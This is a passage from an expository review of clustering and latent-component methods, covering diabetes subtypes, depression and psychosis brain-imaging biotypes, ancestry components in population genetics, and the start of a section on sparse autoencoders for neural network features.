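Critics of discrete subtypes often prefer a "palette" model, in which several defects combine in different proportions in each person. Ahlqvist and colleagues accept that the mechanisms overlap but assume that one dominates in most patients. The extra cluster found in Indian patients, which combines insulin deficiency and insulin resistance, fits the palette model more easily.

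The subtypes may be useful even if the palette model is right. A doctor can use one label to anticipate several complications, whereas a prediction model usually covers a single outcome. Dennis and colleagues, replying to Ahlqvist, Tuomi and Groop, agreed that clusters might give insights into causes that their own models would not, and that both approaches had a role.

### Choosing drugs without subtypes

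Nair and colleagues (2022) kept the overall picture of each patient but dropped the fixed groups. *Animal Models for Understanding the Mechanisms of Beta Cell Death* describes how they applied an algorithm called DDRTree to nine measurements taken at diagnosis from 23,137 Scottish patients. The algorithm compresses the measurements into two dimensions and fits a branching line through the points. Patients with similar measurements are close together on this map, and each of its seven branches has a different pattern of measurements. Someone with a mixed condition can fall between branches, and a slightly higher BMI should usually move a patient a short way instead of into another category.

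But DDRTree is designed to draw a tree, just as k-means is to return k groups, so the branches need independent support too. *Heterogeneity of glycaemic phenotypes in type 1 diabetes* applied the same algorithm to different measurements from 618 people with type 1 diabetes and also identified seven phenotypes.

Mori and colleagues know of only one trial designed to test whether the subtypes respond differently to treatment. In it, Dwibedi and colleagues gave two newer kinds of drug, GLP-1 receptor agonists and SGLT2 inhibitors, to 126 insulin-deficient and 113 insulin-resistant patients. The GLP-1 drug lowered HbA1c more than the SGLT2 inhibitor did, by 8.6 mmol/mol in the insulin-deficient group and 7.8 in the insulin-resistant group. The difference of 0.8 between the groups was far below the 3.5 that the trial was designed to detect. The GLP-1 drug's advantage did depend on initial HbA1c,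 one of the continuous variables used to define the subtypes. The trial lasted only six months. It excluded people with more advanced disease, so the two groups were less distinct than in Sweden. It also focused on glucose, although supporters of the subtypes mainly hope to protect the kidneys and heart.

In TriMaster, another trial, patients tried three drugs in turn, and their responses varied with BMI and kidney function. Most guidelines still give much the same advice to everyone with type 2 diabetes. An international consensus report in 2023 favoured individual prediction models for choosing treatment, and recommended reporting how uncertain it is whenever a patient is assigned to a subtype.

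Dennis and colleagues published such a model in 2025. It uses nine routine measurements, including age, BMI, HbA1c and kidney function, to predict how much each of five types of drug will lower a patient's HbA1c after a year. They built it from more than 100,000 courses of treatment in British primary care. The model gives the two women with nearly identical BMIs the same recommendation. In British records not used to build the model, patients whose drug matched its recommendation had an HbA1c about 5 mmol/mol lower than those whose drug did not. In clinical trials, where patients started with lower HbA1c, the benefit was about 2 mmol/mol.

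The review by Mori and colleagues, which Dennis co-wrote, presents the model as a promising alternative to subtypes but also lists its weaknesses. The model chooses drugs for their effect on glucose. Also, doctors had decided who got which drug in the British records, so the patients being compared may have differed in other ways. Mori and colleagues suggest a randomized trial in which some doctors use the model and others prescribe as usual.

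## Brain-imaging subtypes of depression and psychosis

Matching patients to treatments is harder in depression than in diabetes because no laboratory test identifies depression. Psychiatrists diagnose it when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, so two patients with the diagnosis may share only one symptom. Some researchers have instead looked for biotypes, groups of patients with similar brain activity. They hope that patients of the same biotype have the same underlying problem and will respond to the same treatment.

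### Four biotypes of depression

Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016), in *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, looked for biotypes in 220 patients from New York and Toronto. All were depressed at the time and had not improved on at least two antidepressants. Each patient rested in a functional MRI scanner, which tracks the changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. The researchers divided the brain into 258 regions and calculated how closely the signals from each of the roughly 33,000 pairs of regions rose and fell together in each patient. This correlation is called a "connection", even if no nerve fibre links the two regions.

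The analysis had three steps:

1. Keep the connections that correlate with at least one of 17 symptoms on Hamilton's depression scale. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, who checked the details with the original team, put the number kept at about 178.
2. Combine these connections into two scores for each patient, using canonical correlation analysis.
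3. Cluster the patients by their two scores.

Canonical correlation analysis looks for what two sets of variables have in common. Call a patient's connections x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub> and so on, and the symptoms y<sub>1</sub>, y<sub>2</sub> and so on. The method forms a brain score and a symptom score,

u = a<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + a<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + …

v = b<sub>1</sub>y<sub>1</sub> + b<sub>2</sub>y<sub>2</sub> + …

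and chooses all the weights a and b so that u and v correlate as highly as possible across patients. It then finds a second pair of scores in the same way, with the condition that they don't correlate with the first pair.

In the 220 patients, the first brain score correlated with anhedonia (a loss of pleasure) and slowed movement, and the second with anxiety and insomnia. The correlations between brain scores and symptom scores were about 0.95 and 0.97, which is extremely high for correlations between brain scans and symptoms.

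For the last step, Drysdale and colleagues used hierarchical clustering. The algorithm starts with every patient in a separate cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters whose merger adds least to the spread within clusters. These merges form a tree, and the researcher decides where to cut it. Drysdale and colleagues cut it into four clusters, mainly because that number gave the highest ratio of variance between clusters to variance within them.

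They then looked at 124 patients who had received five weeks of transcranial magnetic stimulation to a region at the front of the brain. In this treatment, a coil sends magnetic pulses through the skull. The researchers counted a patient as improved if the Hamilton score fell by more than a quarter.

| Biotype | Symptoms that stood out | Improved after stimulation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anxiety, fatigue | 33 of 40 (82.5%) |
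| 2 | Fatigue | 4 of 16 (25.0%) |
| 3 | Anhedonia, slowed movement | 25 of 41 (61.0%) |
| 4 | Anxiety, anhedonia, slowed movement | 8 of 27 (29.6%) |

This is the most impressive result in the paper, because the researchers did not use treatment outcomes to form the clusters. But all 124 patients received the stimulation, so we can't tell from the table which patients responded to it and which would have improved on anything. A program that predicted improvement from connections alone was right 78.3 per cent of the time, and adding the biotype raised this to 89.6 per cent. The two continuous brain scores might have helped as much as the biotype. Accuracy was similar in a further 30 patients, but that is a small group.

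The biotypes were also fairly stable. When 50 patients had a second scan four to six weeks later, 90 per cent got the same biotype. This suggests the scans measure something lasting about a person, though it could still vary continuously from person to person rather than fall into distinct types.

### Selecting and testing on the same patients

Dinga and colleagues applied the same procedure to 187 Dutch patients with depression, an anxiety disorder or both. They had 37,675 connections and 17 symptoms, which makes about 640,000 correlations. Even if no connection were related to any symptom, the correlations in a sample of 187 would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.07, and the 150 most extreme would all be stronger than about 0.27. Dinga and colleagues kept 150 connections, in proportion to their sample, so every one of them would look related to some symptom. Those relations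 would vanish in new patients. They would still appear in a test on the original patients, because the connections were selected for their correlations in those patients. Testing a result on the same data used to select it is a mistake called circular analysis, or double dipping.

Canonical correlation adds to the problem when there are nearly as many variables as patients. Even 150 columns of random numbers would explain, on average, 150/186 or 81 per cent of the variance in any one symptom among 187 people, which is a correlation of about 0.90. The method can also choose the weights of the 17 symptoms, which pushes the correlation higher. For large sets of unrelated bell-curve variables, the highest correlation is about

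√(a(1 − b)) + √(b(1 − a))

where a is the number of connections and b the number of symptoms, each divided by one less than the number of patients. With a = 150/186 and b = 17/186, this gives 0.99.

Dinga and colleagues got correlations of 0.99 for the first pair of scores and 0.97 for the second. The formula also gives 0.99 for 178 connections and 220 patients, so the original correlations of 0.95 and 0.97 are no higher than unrelated data could produce. Correlations this high mean that the brain scores almost duplicate the symptom scores, so clusters formed from the brain scores were bound to differ in symptoms, which was one of the original findings.

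The usual significance test does not account for the selection step, and in the Dutch data it gave a p-value below 0.0001. Dinga and colleagues replaced it with a permutation test. They shuffled the symptoms 1,999 times so that each patient had someone else's, and repeated the selection and the canonical correlation each time. The first correlation was at least as high as the real one in 64 per cent of the shuffled data sets.

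They also tested the scores on held-out patients. They chose the connections and weights using nine tenths of the patients, calculated scores for the remaining tenth, and repeated this with a different tenth until every patient had been held out. The average correlations fell from 0.99 and 0.97 to 0.07 and −0.07.

### Clusters from a single cloud

Dinga and colleagues tested the clusters separately. In their data, the ratio of variance between clusters to variance within them was highest with three clusters. So was the silhouette index, which measures how much closer patients are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one, on a scale from −1 to 1. But some number of clusters always scores highest, even when the data contain no real clusters.

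For a null model, they drew 187 points from a single two-dimensional bell curve with the same spread and correlation as the real brain scores. They clustered these points in the same way, recorded the best value of each index, and repeated this many times. The variance ratio was at least as high as in the real data in 45 per cent of the simulations, and the silhouette index was at least as high in 19 per cent. The Dutch data therefore gave no reason to believe there were three groups, or any number above one. Researchers have since used networks with random weights as a comparable null model for SAEs.

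The clusters were also unstable. Leaving out a single patient and repeating the whole procedure changed the weights greatly and moved many patients to other clusters. Drysdale and colleagues had checked stability only by resampling after fixing the connections and weights.

The replication differed from the original study in several ways. A quarter of the Dutch patients had only an anxiety disorder, and 30 per cent of the sample were not depressed when scanned. The Dutch patients rated their own symptoms, whereas clinicians had rated those of the American and Canadian patients. Dinga and colleagues did not test magnetic stimulation. They accept that such differences could explain why they found no relation between connections and symptoms. Their argument about the method doesn't depend on the sample, however, because the procedure can return near-perfect correlations and tidy clusters from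 data that contain neither.

They also acknowledge some evidence on the other side. Drysdale and colleagues had used scans alone to assign patients outside the original 220 to biotypes, and each group's symptoms resembled those of the same biotype among the 220. This suggests that the scans carry some information about symptoms. It could happen without four distinct groups, though, because a continuous relation between scans and symptoms would have the same effect.

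### The original group's reply

Grosenick, Shi and colleagues, in *Functional and Optogenetic Approaches to Discovering Stable Subtype-Specific Circuit Mechanisms in Depression*, reanalysed the 220 patients and tested the correlations on held-out data, which the first paper had not done. They split the patients at random 1,000 times, each time using 90 per cent to choose connections and weights and the other 10 per cent to test the result. The typical held-out correlation was 0.56 with 20 connections and fell towards 0.1 as they added more, up to 190. The original analysis had used about 178, so these results support Dinga's criticism of it, but they also give good evidence that some relation exists.

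Grosenick and colleagues then added regularization, a penalty that keeps the weights small to reduce fitting to noise. The best version used 160 connections and had a correlation of 0.74 in held-out patients. This is probably too high, because they tested more than a thousand combinations of settings on those same patients and picked the best. In the 2018 preprint of the reply, they noted that anyone interested in prediction would need another test set that wasn't used to choose the settings. Still, tuning alone seems unlikely to have raised the correlation from zero to 0.74.

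They attributed the Dutch result partly to the mixture of diagnoses. To check, they took scans of 184 of their own patients with depression or anxiety disorders, collected on four machines, and prepared them as Dinga and colleagues had. Ten of 16 symptoms still had more correlations with connections than chance would predict, compared with 14 of 16 in the original patients, but the effects were small. This fits their explanation, but they changed both the patients and how the scans were prepared, so we can't tell from the comparison which mattered.

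The reply defends the brain scores but doesn't test whether patients form separate clusters along them. A later study with regularization, *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity* (2024), used 328 patients and 461 healthy people scanned at one site. It found three scores that generalized to held-out data, one for depressed mood and anxiety, one for anhedonia and one for insomnia. Clustering patients on these scores again produced four subtypes that differed in their response to magnetic stimulation. But in the first study, anxiety and insomnia belonged to the same score. The two sets of subtypes therefore divide patients differently, and finding four in both studies is weak evidence that they are the same groups.

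Grosenick and colleagues also proposed using animals to test whether particular connections cause symptoms. They describe an experiment in which researchers used light to make certain cells at the front of rats' brains more excitable. This strengthened connections with regions involved in reward, much as in biotypes 3 and 4, and reduced the rats' preference for sugar water. Researchers commonly use that reduction as a stand-in for anhedonia. The experiment shows that such a change can reduce reward-seeking in rats, but as Grosenick and colleagues say, it doesn't show that the same mechanism operates in patients with those biotypes.

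### Six biotypes and a stricter test

In *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) avoided the circular step by choosing 41 measures of six brain circuits from earlier research and theory, without looking at how the measures related to symptoms in their own 801 patients. They took some measures while patients rested and others during tasks, such as looking at emotional faces or holding back a button press. Almost none of the patients were taking medication.

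Tozzi and colleagues found six biotypes by hierarchical clustering and tested them against Dinga's null model, which simulates data from a single bell-curve cloud. The silhouette index was 0.065, higher than in 98.4 per cent of the simulations. The data therefore depart from such a cloud, but an index so close to zero means the clusters overlap almost completely. A single cloud with skewed measurements might also give a higher index than the simulations, as in the dispute over the four personality types.

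Every solution with five or more clusters passed the test, so the test isn't evidence for six in particular either. Tozzi and colleagues preferred six partly because one of the resulting groups, which had 15 people, showed the weak response during cognitive control that their theory predicted. When they left out a random fifth of the patients and clustered the rest again, the agreement with the original groups was 0.35, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

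They also tried three sets of resting-state measures from earlier biotype studies on their own patients. None beat the null model, and neither did their own resting-state measures without the task measures. One of the three sets, based on a network around a single brain region, had a much higher silhouette index than the 41 measures did, but a raw index can mislead because some kinds of data give high values even when they contain no separate clusters.

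The treatment results are tentative. Among patients with an overactive cognitive control circuit, 64 per cent responded to the antidepressant venlafaxine, a better result than other patients had. Patients in a biotype with strong connections at rest did better with a behavioural therapy. But 90 per cent of the treatment comparisons had fewer than ten patients in a group, and Tozzi and colleagues could not check any of the treatment results in held-out data. Most of the differences in symptoms were small, and most did not reach significance in both halves of a split sample. Tozzi and colleagues recommend testing the biotypes by using them to assign new patients to treatments.

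### Biotypes of psychosis

The Bipolar-Schizophrenia Network for Intermediate Phenotypes (B-SNIP), an American research consortium, began instead with tests of thinking, eye movement and self-control, and recordings of the brain's electrical response to sounds. Its patients had schizophrenia, bipolar disorder with psychosis, or schizoaffective disorder, which combines features of the two. According to *Systematic Review of Functional MRI Applications for Psychiatric Disease Subtyping*, the first study, by Brett Clementz and colleagues in 2016, tested 711 patients and 883 of their relatives.

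*Markers of Schizophrenia* describes three biotypes produced by clustering. Biotype 1 has poor cognition and weak sensory and motor responses. Biotype 2 has moderate cognitive problems and overly strong responses. Biotype 3 is close to normal on both. The biotypes cut across the three diagnoses.

*Volume and Tempo*, a 2026 paper on the biotypes, reports that Clementz and colleagues (2022) replicated the three patterns in an independent group of patients. The consortium later revised its electrical measures and repeated the analysis with 1,907 patients. In *Differentiating Biomarker Features and Familial Characteristics of B-SNIP Psychosis Biotypes*, Parker, Trotti and colleagues (2024) condensed the measurements into 11 factors and used 24 methods to choose the number of groups. Together, the methods favoured three.

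This record of replication is better than that of any of the depression biotypes. But as with diabetes, finding similar clusters in new patients doesn't show that the groups are separate, and methods for choosing the best number of clusters don't necessarily test whether any clusters exist.

*Supervised machine learning classification of psychosis biotypes based on brain structure* provides independent evidence because it used grey matter density, which played no part in the clustering. In a sample of 557 patients and 251 healthy controls, a program's accuracy in distinguishing patients from controls was 0.70 for biotype 1, 0.65 for biotype 2 and 0.56 for biotype 3, where 0.50 is chance. For the three traditional diagnoses it was 0.64, 0.64 and 0.59. The averages are almost the same, so on this test the biotypes as a set were hardly better than the diagnoses they are meant to improve on.

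Biotype 1 was the only biotype whose program did not misclassify patients from the other two as its own. But people whose brains looked more like biotype 1 tended to have had lower estimated intellectual ability before any illness, whichever group they belonged to. Loss of grey matter is greatest in biotype 1, intermediate in biotype 2 and least in biotype 3, which could reflect a continuum of impairment. Biotype 2's unusually strong responses are harder to fit on such a continuum, so they are better evidence that the biotypes differ in the kind of problem as well as its severity.

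### Why some subtypes held up better

The number of patients per variable explains much of the difference. Drysdale and colleagues had little more than one patient per connection in their canonical correlation, although textbooks that Dinga and colleagues cite recommend between 10 and 42 per variable. Tozzi and colleagues had about 20 patients per measure, and Parker and colleagues had over 170 per factor. A large sample makes an algorithm's divisions less dependent on a few patients, but it doesn't prevent the algorithm from dividing a continuum.

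Without a common null model or set of measures, studies of depression still disagree about its subtypes. *Dimensional Neuroimaging Endophenotypes*, a 2024 review, lists resting-state studies that found two, three and four subtypes, and notes that two of the studies reported opposite relations between subtypes and symptoms. In 2026, *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health* reported three subtypes in each of two data sets, using an algorithm that chooses the number of subtypes automatically. This replication is useful, but it doesn't settle which earlier division was right. Taxometric studies of mental disorders mostly favour continua rather than distinct categories, which suggests that none of the divisions may be right.

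Tests on held-out data have supported the continuous scores better than the groups. Reasonable evidence now suggests that some patterns of brain connection are associated with some symptoms in severely depressed patients, and a psychiatrist could use such a score without deciding how many biotypes there are. *Parsing Clinical and Neurobiological Sources of Heterogeneity in Depression* (2025) reports that patients with the same clinical presentation can have different brain profiles, so scans may provide information that an interview would not.

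The most useful evidence for treatment compares how the same kind of patient responds to different treatments. *Application of the research domain criteria in early-phase clinical development*, a 2026 review, describes the PReDICT trial, in which how strongly the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear, responded distinguished patients who improved with cognitive behavioural therapy from those who improved with common antidepressants. A trial of biotypes could randomize patients within each biotype to two treatments and check whether the better treatment differs between biotypes. If it does, researchers would still have to compare the biotypes with the continuous scores, as Dennis and colleagues did for the diabetes subtypes.

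## Ancestry components in human genetics

Biotypes put each patient in one group, even a patient close to the border. Geneticists often describe a person as a mixture instead, for example 75 per cent one ancestry component and 25 per cent another. *Inference of Population Structure Using Multilocus Genotype Data* (Pritchard, Stephens and Donnelly, 2000) introduced STRUCTURE, the best-known program for inferring such components. *Fast model-based estimation of ancestry in unrelated individuals* (Alexander, Novembre and Lange, 2009) described ADMIXTURE, a faster program based on the same model.

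### Source populations and mixtures

Both programs analyse genetic markers, which are places in the genome where people differ. Suppose each marker has two variants, and everyone has two copies of the marker, one from each parent. The model assumes K source populations, each with its own frequency of the first variant at every marker. If a person gets a fraction q<sub>k</sub> of their genome from population k, the chance that one of their copies of marker j is the first variant is

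p<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>k</sub> q<sub>k</sub>f<sub>kj</sub>

where f<sub>kj</sub> is the variant's frequency in population k. This is the formula for word frequencies in LDA, with people in place of documents and source populations in place of topics.

If a variant has a frequency of 0.8 in source population A and 0.2 in source population B, then for someone with three quarters of their ancestry from A and one quarter from B, the probability p that each copy of the site carries the variant is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.65. The model treats the person's two copies of the site as independent draws, so the probability that both carry the variant is 0.65², or 0.42. The probability that only one does is 0.46, and the probability that neither does is 0.12.

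To estimate someone's ancestry, we work backwards from their genetic variants. Suppose we have 100 markers with these frequencies, and 130 of the person's 200 copies are the first variant. If q is the share of ancestry from A, the expected proportion of copies that are the first variant is 0.2 + 0.6q. Setting this equal to 130/200 gives q = 0.75, with a standard error of about 0.06.

The frequencies are unknown too, like the topics in LDA, so the programs alternate between estimating them and estimating everyone's proportions. With 1,000 people, 10,000 markers and three source populations, there are 33,000 quantities to estimate. Errors in the frequencies can compensate for errors in the proportions. For example, if the frequency in A were 0.65 instead of 0.8, describing our person as an unmixed member of A would fit the data just as well.

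Unmixed people in the sample help to prevent this. Alexander and colleagues analysed people of Mexican ancestry from Los Angeles without any Native Americans for comparison. STRUCTURE placed the group about midway between the European component and a third one, while ADMIXTURE placed it closer to the third. The two sets of estimates were almost perfectly correlated, so they ranked people by European ancestry in nearly the same order but differed on how much each person had.

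As with k-means, the user chooses K and gets K components whatever the data. A surplus component may be nearly empty, or it may split a real population. When Pritchard and colleagues simulated two populations and asked for three components, the method split one population between two components. They also described a species spread over a continuous plain, with gene frequencies that change gradually across it. A biologist who samples the species at K places might infer K clusters, but that number would depend only on the choice of sampling sites.

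### Five continents and the Kalash

Rosenberg, Pritchard and colleagues (2002), in *Genetic structure of human populations*, ran the program STRUCTURE on 377 genetic markers from 1,056 people in 52 populations. They gave the program no information about where anyone came from. With the number of components (K) set to 5, the components largely matched Africa, Europe together with western and southern Asia, East Asia, Oceania, and the Americas. Serre and Pääbo (2004), in *Evidence for Gradients of Human Genetic Diversity Within and Among Continents*, report that many people took this as evidence that human genetic diversity falls into discrete groups. Some saw such groups as genetic support for races.

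The program found five components because the researchers had asked for five. When they asked for six, the sixth consisted mostly of the Kalash, an isolated people in Pakistan. Anyone who takes the first result as proof of five races has to explain why the second doesn't make the Kalash a separate race. In a later analysis with more genetic markers, the sixth component sometimes divided Native Americans instead.

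The components also reflect only a small part of human genetic variation. Differences among people within the same population accounted for 93 to 95 per cent of it, and differences among the major groups for 3 to 5 per cent. The program could still sort people by region because small differences in allele frequency add up over hundreds of markers.

### The dispute over sampling

Serre and Pääbo suspected that the clusters came from gaps between the places where researchers had collected DNA. They compared 89 people from 15 populations in western Europe, sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia with 90 people spread more evenly around the world. With two components (K = 2), STRUCTURE assigned 83 per cent of the first sample almost entirely to one or the other. The components separated Africans from everyone else. In the second sample, everyone was a nearly even mixture of both.

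They had only 20 markers and acknowledged that their result didn't rule out genetic subdivisions, so they also analyzed about five people from each of the 52 populations in the 2002 study. This time most people were mixtures, and their proportions changed gradually with geography, for instance from western Europe to Southeast Asia.

However, Serre and Pääbo had also dropped the 2002 analysis's assumption that gene frequencies in different populations are correlated because the populations share ancestors. This assumption helps the program tell similar populations apart. When they restored it for one of their samples with equal numbers from each population, the continental clusters came back, so equal numbers alone were not enough to remove the clusters. *Re-situations of scientific knowledge*, a case study of the dispute, notes that they had changed both the data and the model while keeping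 the same software.

Rosenberg, Mahajan and colleagues (2005) replied in *Clines, Clusters, and the Effect of Study Design*, using 993 markers and 367,220 runs of STRUCTURE. They measured how strongly each run assigned people to single components. With everything else held constant, sample size explained an average of 51 per cent of the variation in this measure and the number of markers 45 per cent, but the geographic spread of the sample explained 4.5 per cent. More evenly spread samples usually gave slightly stronger clustering, the opposite of what Serre and Pääbo had found.

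This is good evidence that uneven sampling within the collection did not create the clusters. But the collection included no Native people from North America and only one North African group, so gaps in its coverage could still have affected the results.

Rosenberg and colleagues then compared the genetic distance between pairs of populations with the distance a traveller would cover between them. Leaving out three unusual populations, they fitted the equation

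genetic distance = 0.0032 + 0.0049D + 0.0153B

where D is the journey in thousands of kilometres and B is 1 if it crosses an ocean, the Himalayas or the Sahara, and 0 otherwise. Two populations 5,000 kilometres apart have a predicted genetic distance of 0.028 without a barrier and 0.043 with one. Crossing a barrier adds as much as travelling another 3,100 kilometres. Yet adding barriers to the equation raised the variance it explained only from 69 to 73 per cent. The barriers also coincide with the borders of clusters found in the same people, so this isn't an independent test of the clusters.

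By this point the two sides disagreed less than the titles of their papers suggest. Serre and Pääbo accepted that enough markers can reveal small differences between continents, and that much of the disagreement was about how to present the data. Rosenberg and colleagues agreed that gene frequencies vary gradually and called the jumps a small part of human variation. They also denied that their clusters supported any concept of "biological race". Bradburd, Coop and Ralph later combined gradual variation and discrete clusters in one model, in *Inferring Continuous and Discrete Population Genetic Structure Across Space* (2018).

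### Three histories with the same bar plot

Researchers usually display ancestry components as a bar plot, in which each person is a thin bar divided into K colours. It is tempting to read a bar of one colour as pure descent from an ancient population, and a bar of several colours as a record of mixing. Lawson, van Dorp and Falush (2018), in *A tutorial on how not to over-interpret STRUCTURE and ADMIXTURE bar plots*, simulated 13 populations and ran ADMIXTURE with K = 11. They concentrated on four of the populations, P1 to P4, and gave P2 three different histories:

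- In "recent admixture", people from P1, P3 and P4 mixed 15 generations ago and contributed 50, 35 and 15 per cent of P2's ancestry.
- In "ghost admixture", P2 is half P1 and half a population that nobody sampled, whose closest relative is P3. Neither P3 nor P4 contributed anything.
- In "recent bottleneck", P1 and P2 were a single population until 20 generations ago. P1 then shrank to a small number of people, so its gene frequencies changed quickly by chance, a process called drift. There was no mixing.

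The three bar plots are almost identical. In each, P2 looks like a mixture of P1, P3 and P4, which is right only for the first history. In the second history, the program has no component for the unsampled population, so it substitutes a blend of that population's relatives. In the third, drift has made P1 so distinctive that it gets a component almost to itself. P2 shares part of that component, and the program fills in the rest of P2's ancestry from the next closest populations. As with general intelligence and the theories that compete with it, different causes produce nearly the same summary of the data.

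Lawson and colleagues separated the histories with information that the bar plot leaves out. For each stretch of a person's genome, a program called CHROMOPAINTER finds the closest match among the other people in the sample. The shares of matches from each population make up the person's "palette". If the mixture model is right, someone who is 50 per cent component 1, 35 per cent component 2 and 15 per cent component 3 should have a palette that combines those components' palettes in the same proportions. Lawson and colleagues' program badMIXTURE finds the component palettes that best fit everyone, then subtracts each person's predicted palette from their actual one to get the residuals.

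Under recent admixture, the residuals had no systematic pattern. Under the other two histories, members of P2 matched one another much more often than predicted. Recent mixing should produce few matches within P2, because at any point in the genome two members of P2 have the same source with probability 0.5² + 0.35² + 0.15² = 0.395, while a member of P2 and a member of P1 have the same source with probability 0.5. If P2 has a long history of its own, or never mixed at all, its members share more ancestry with one another.

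The residuals were similar in the ghost and bottleneck scenarios, so they show that the mixture model is wrong without identifying the right history. The component palettes gave some evidence for telling the two apart, since they were more uniform in the ghost scenario. The check needs plenty of data, and with few markers the pattern may be hard to distinguish from noise.

Among the Ari of Ethiopia, bar plots of ancestry showed Blacksmiths as a solid block of one colour and Cultivators as a mixture. Two research teams tentatively concluded that the groups had different origins, and one suggested that the Blacksmiths might descend from people who lived there before farming arrived. Van Dorp and colleagues got similar bar plots, but further tests indicated that the two groups had split from a common population. The Blacksmiths then went through a bottleneck, probably because other people marginalised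 them. Once the researchers accounted for genetic drift, the two groups had almost identical ancestry.

A group can also look mixed because the sample contains few people like it. In a study designed to compare Melanesian populations, the only Europeans were French. For every K from 2 to 9, the French appeared to be a mixture of East Asians and Melanesians. They got their own component only at K = 10.

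The residual check sometimes supports the components. An earlier study had described the ancestry of mainland Indians using four components. The fit was poor at first, but most of the misfit was within particular groups, as recent genetic drift would produce. After correcting for drift, Lawson and colleagues still found evidence of four distinct components. But they warned that the estimated proportions might be unreliable and that nobody could assume any living group descended from only one source.

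### Rules for choosing K

Pritchard and colleagues offered a way to estimate K but called it ad hoc and its assumptions "dubious at best". Many researchers instead use a statistic called ΔK, which looks for the point where adding components suddenly helps less. If L(K) is the average log-likelihood over several runs, a measure of fit, and s(K) is its standard deviation between runs, then

ΔK = |L(K + 1) − 2L(K) + L(K − 1)| / s(K)

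Suppose a sample has two major groups, one of which contains two subgroups. Here are invented results with s = 10 throughout.

| K | Average log-likelihood | ΔK |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −10,000 | cannot be calculated |
| 2 | −9,400 | 40 |
| 3 | −9,200 | 15 |
| 4 | −9,150 | needs K = 5 |

The rule chooses two because the first division improves the fit so much, even though the third component also improves it. In *The K = 2 conundrum*, Janes, Miller and colleagues (2017) also found that ΔK frequently selected two in simulations with more subpopulations. They reviewed 1,264 studies and found that researchers chose K = 2 in 443 of the 822 that used ΔK, and less often in those that didn't. Cullingham, Miller and colleagues examined the problem further in *Confidently identifying the correct K value using the ΔK method* and suspected two causes, one of which was hierarchies like the one in this example.

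ΔK also can't select K = 1, because the formula would need a result for K = 0. A researcher who relies on ΔK will therefore find at least two groups in any sample. *Major inconsistencies of inferred population genetic structure*, a study of horse breeds, reports that ΔK gives an answer even from very few runs, and recommends many more runs than the usual 20.

Lawson and colleagues argue that real data never have a true K for a better rule to find, because groups contain subgroups, vary gradually and mix at different times. The question is whether a given K is a good enough approximation for the purpose, and the same applies to the number of topics in an archive or the dictionary size of an SAE. Looking at several values of K is sensible, but they point out that it also makes it easier to find a plot that supports what the researcher already believed.

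### What the components are good for

Estimated ancestry proportions can be close to the truth when a population's history fits the model. African Americans descend mainly from West Africans and Europeans, two groups that had lived mostly apart for tens of thousands of years before mixing in the last few centuries. STRUCTURE attributes an average of 18 per cent of African Americans' ancestry to the European component, and Lawson and colleagues regard its proportions as reasonably accurate in this case. In simulations where the model was true, Alexander and colleagues found that estimates of a person's ancestry were typically off by at most about 2.5 percentage points.

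The components are also useful when nobody knows whether the history is right. Suppose a disease is more common among people with ancestry from A because of their diet. Any variant common in A will seem to be associated with the disease. Geneticists can reduce such false associations by including ancestry proportions in the statistical model.

Alexander and colleagues tested this with simulated patients and healthy people who differed in ancestry. They set a threshold at which only 0.01 per cent of harmless variants should appear to be associated with the disease. Without a correction, 85 per cent of the harmless variants whose frequencies differed greatly between the two source populations passed it. Including ADMIXTURE's ancestry estimates reduced this to 0.01 per cent. The correction only slightly reduced the share of truly harmful variants detected, from 51 to 49 per cent. That share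 fell to 27 per cent when the patients' ancestry was more unbalanced, but using everyone's true ancestry instead of the estimates gave the same result.

Principal components worked equally well, although they don't assume any source populations. This is strong evidence that the correction doesn't depend on the components being real ancestral groups. It only requires that they track the differences in gene frequency that would otherwise cause false associations. The disagreement about the people from Los Angeles would hardly matter here, because rescaling an ancestry estimate doesn't change what a regression can adjust for.

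### Population descriptors since 2023

In 2023 a committee of the US National Academies recommended that geneticists stop using race as a proxy for genetic variation. It also advised them not to treat groups as distinct, uniform or fixed, and to explain why their descriptors suit each study. For many purposes it preferred measures of genetic similarity, which describe how alike people's DNA is without claiming to identify their ancestors' populations.

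In 2024, All of Us, a large American health research program, published a figure of its participants' genetic data, coloured by self-reported race and ethnicity. Some geneticists objected that it made races look like separate genetic groups. The researchers had used UMAP, an algorithm that places similar people near one another on a flat map but can exaggerate the gaps between groups. UMAP users don't have to choose a number of source populations, but readers can still mistake the gaps for natural boundaries, just as they can mistake the colours in an ancestry bar plot for ancient peoples.

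Recent guidance on bar plots differs. *An Overview of Strategies for Detecting Genotype-Phenotype Associations Across Ancestrally Diverse Populations* warns against reading too much population history into ancestry estimates. The description of *GENOVIS*, a newer plotting package, suggests that mixed bars can indicate gene flow or recent admixture, and that uniform bars may reflect genetic continuity. Both readings are possible, but a bottleneck produced the Ari Blacksmiths' uniform bars.

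*Genetic Structure and Population Affinities of Albanians* takes more care with K. The researchers ran STRUCTURE 20 times for each K from 1 to 6, and considered the runs' fit and consistency as well as ΔK. They took the highest ΔK to indicate only the strongest division among K values of two or more, not that the population was divided at all.

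## Features found by sparse autoencoders in neural networks

Anyone with a copy of a neural network can record every number it computes, whereas geneticists can't observe the history behind an ancestry component. But researchers still disagree about which numbers, or combinations of them, are the network's working parts.

A neuron in a neural network adds up its weighted inputs, applies a simple function to the total, and passes on a single number. Neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's concepts, but many seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they responded to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model was active for pictures of cats' faces and of the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction across many neurons. This works if only a few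 concepts are active on any one input. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for these directions.

People make two claims about the features that SAEs find. The strong claim is that they are the variables the network computes with. The weak claim is that they usefully describe the network's activations, as topics can usefully describe an archive.

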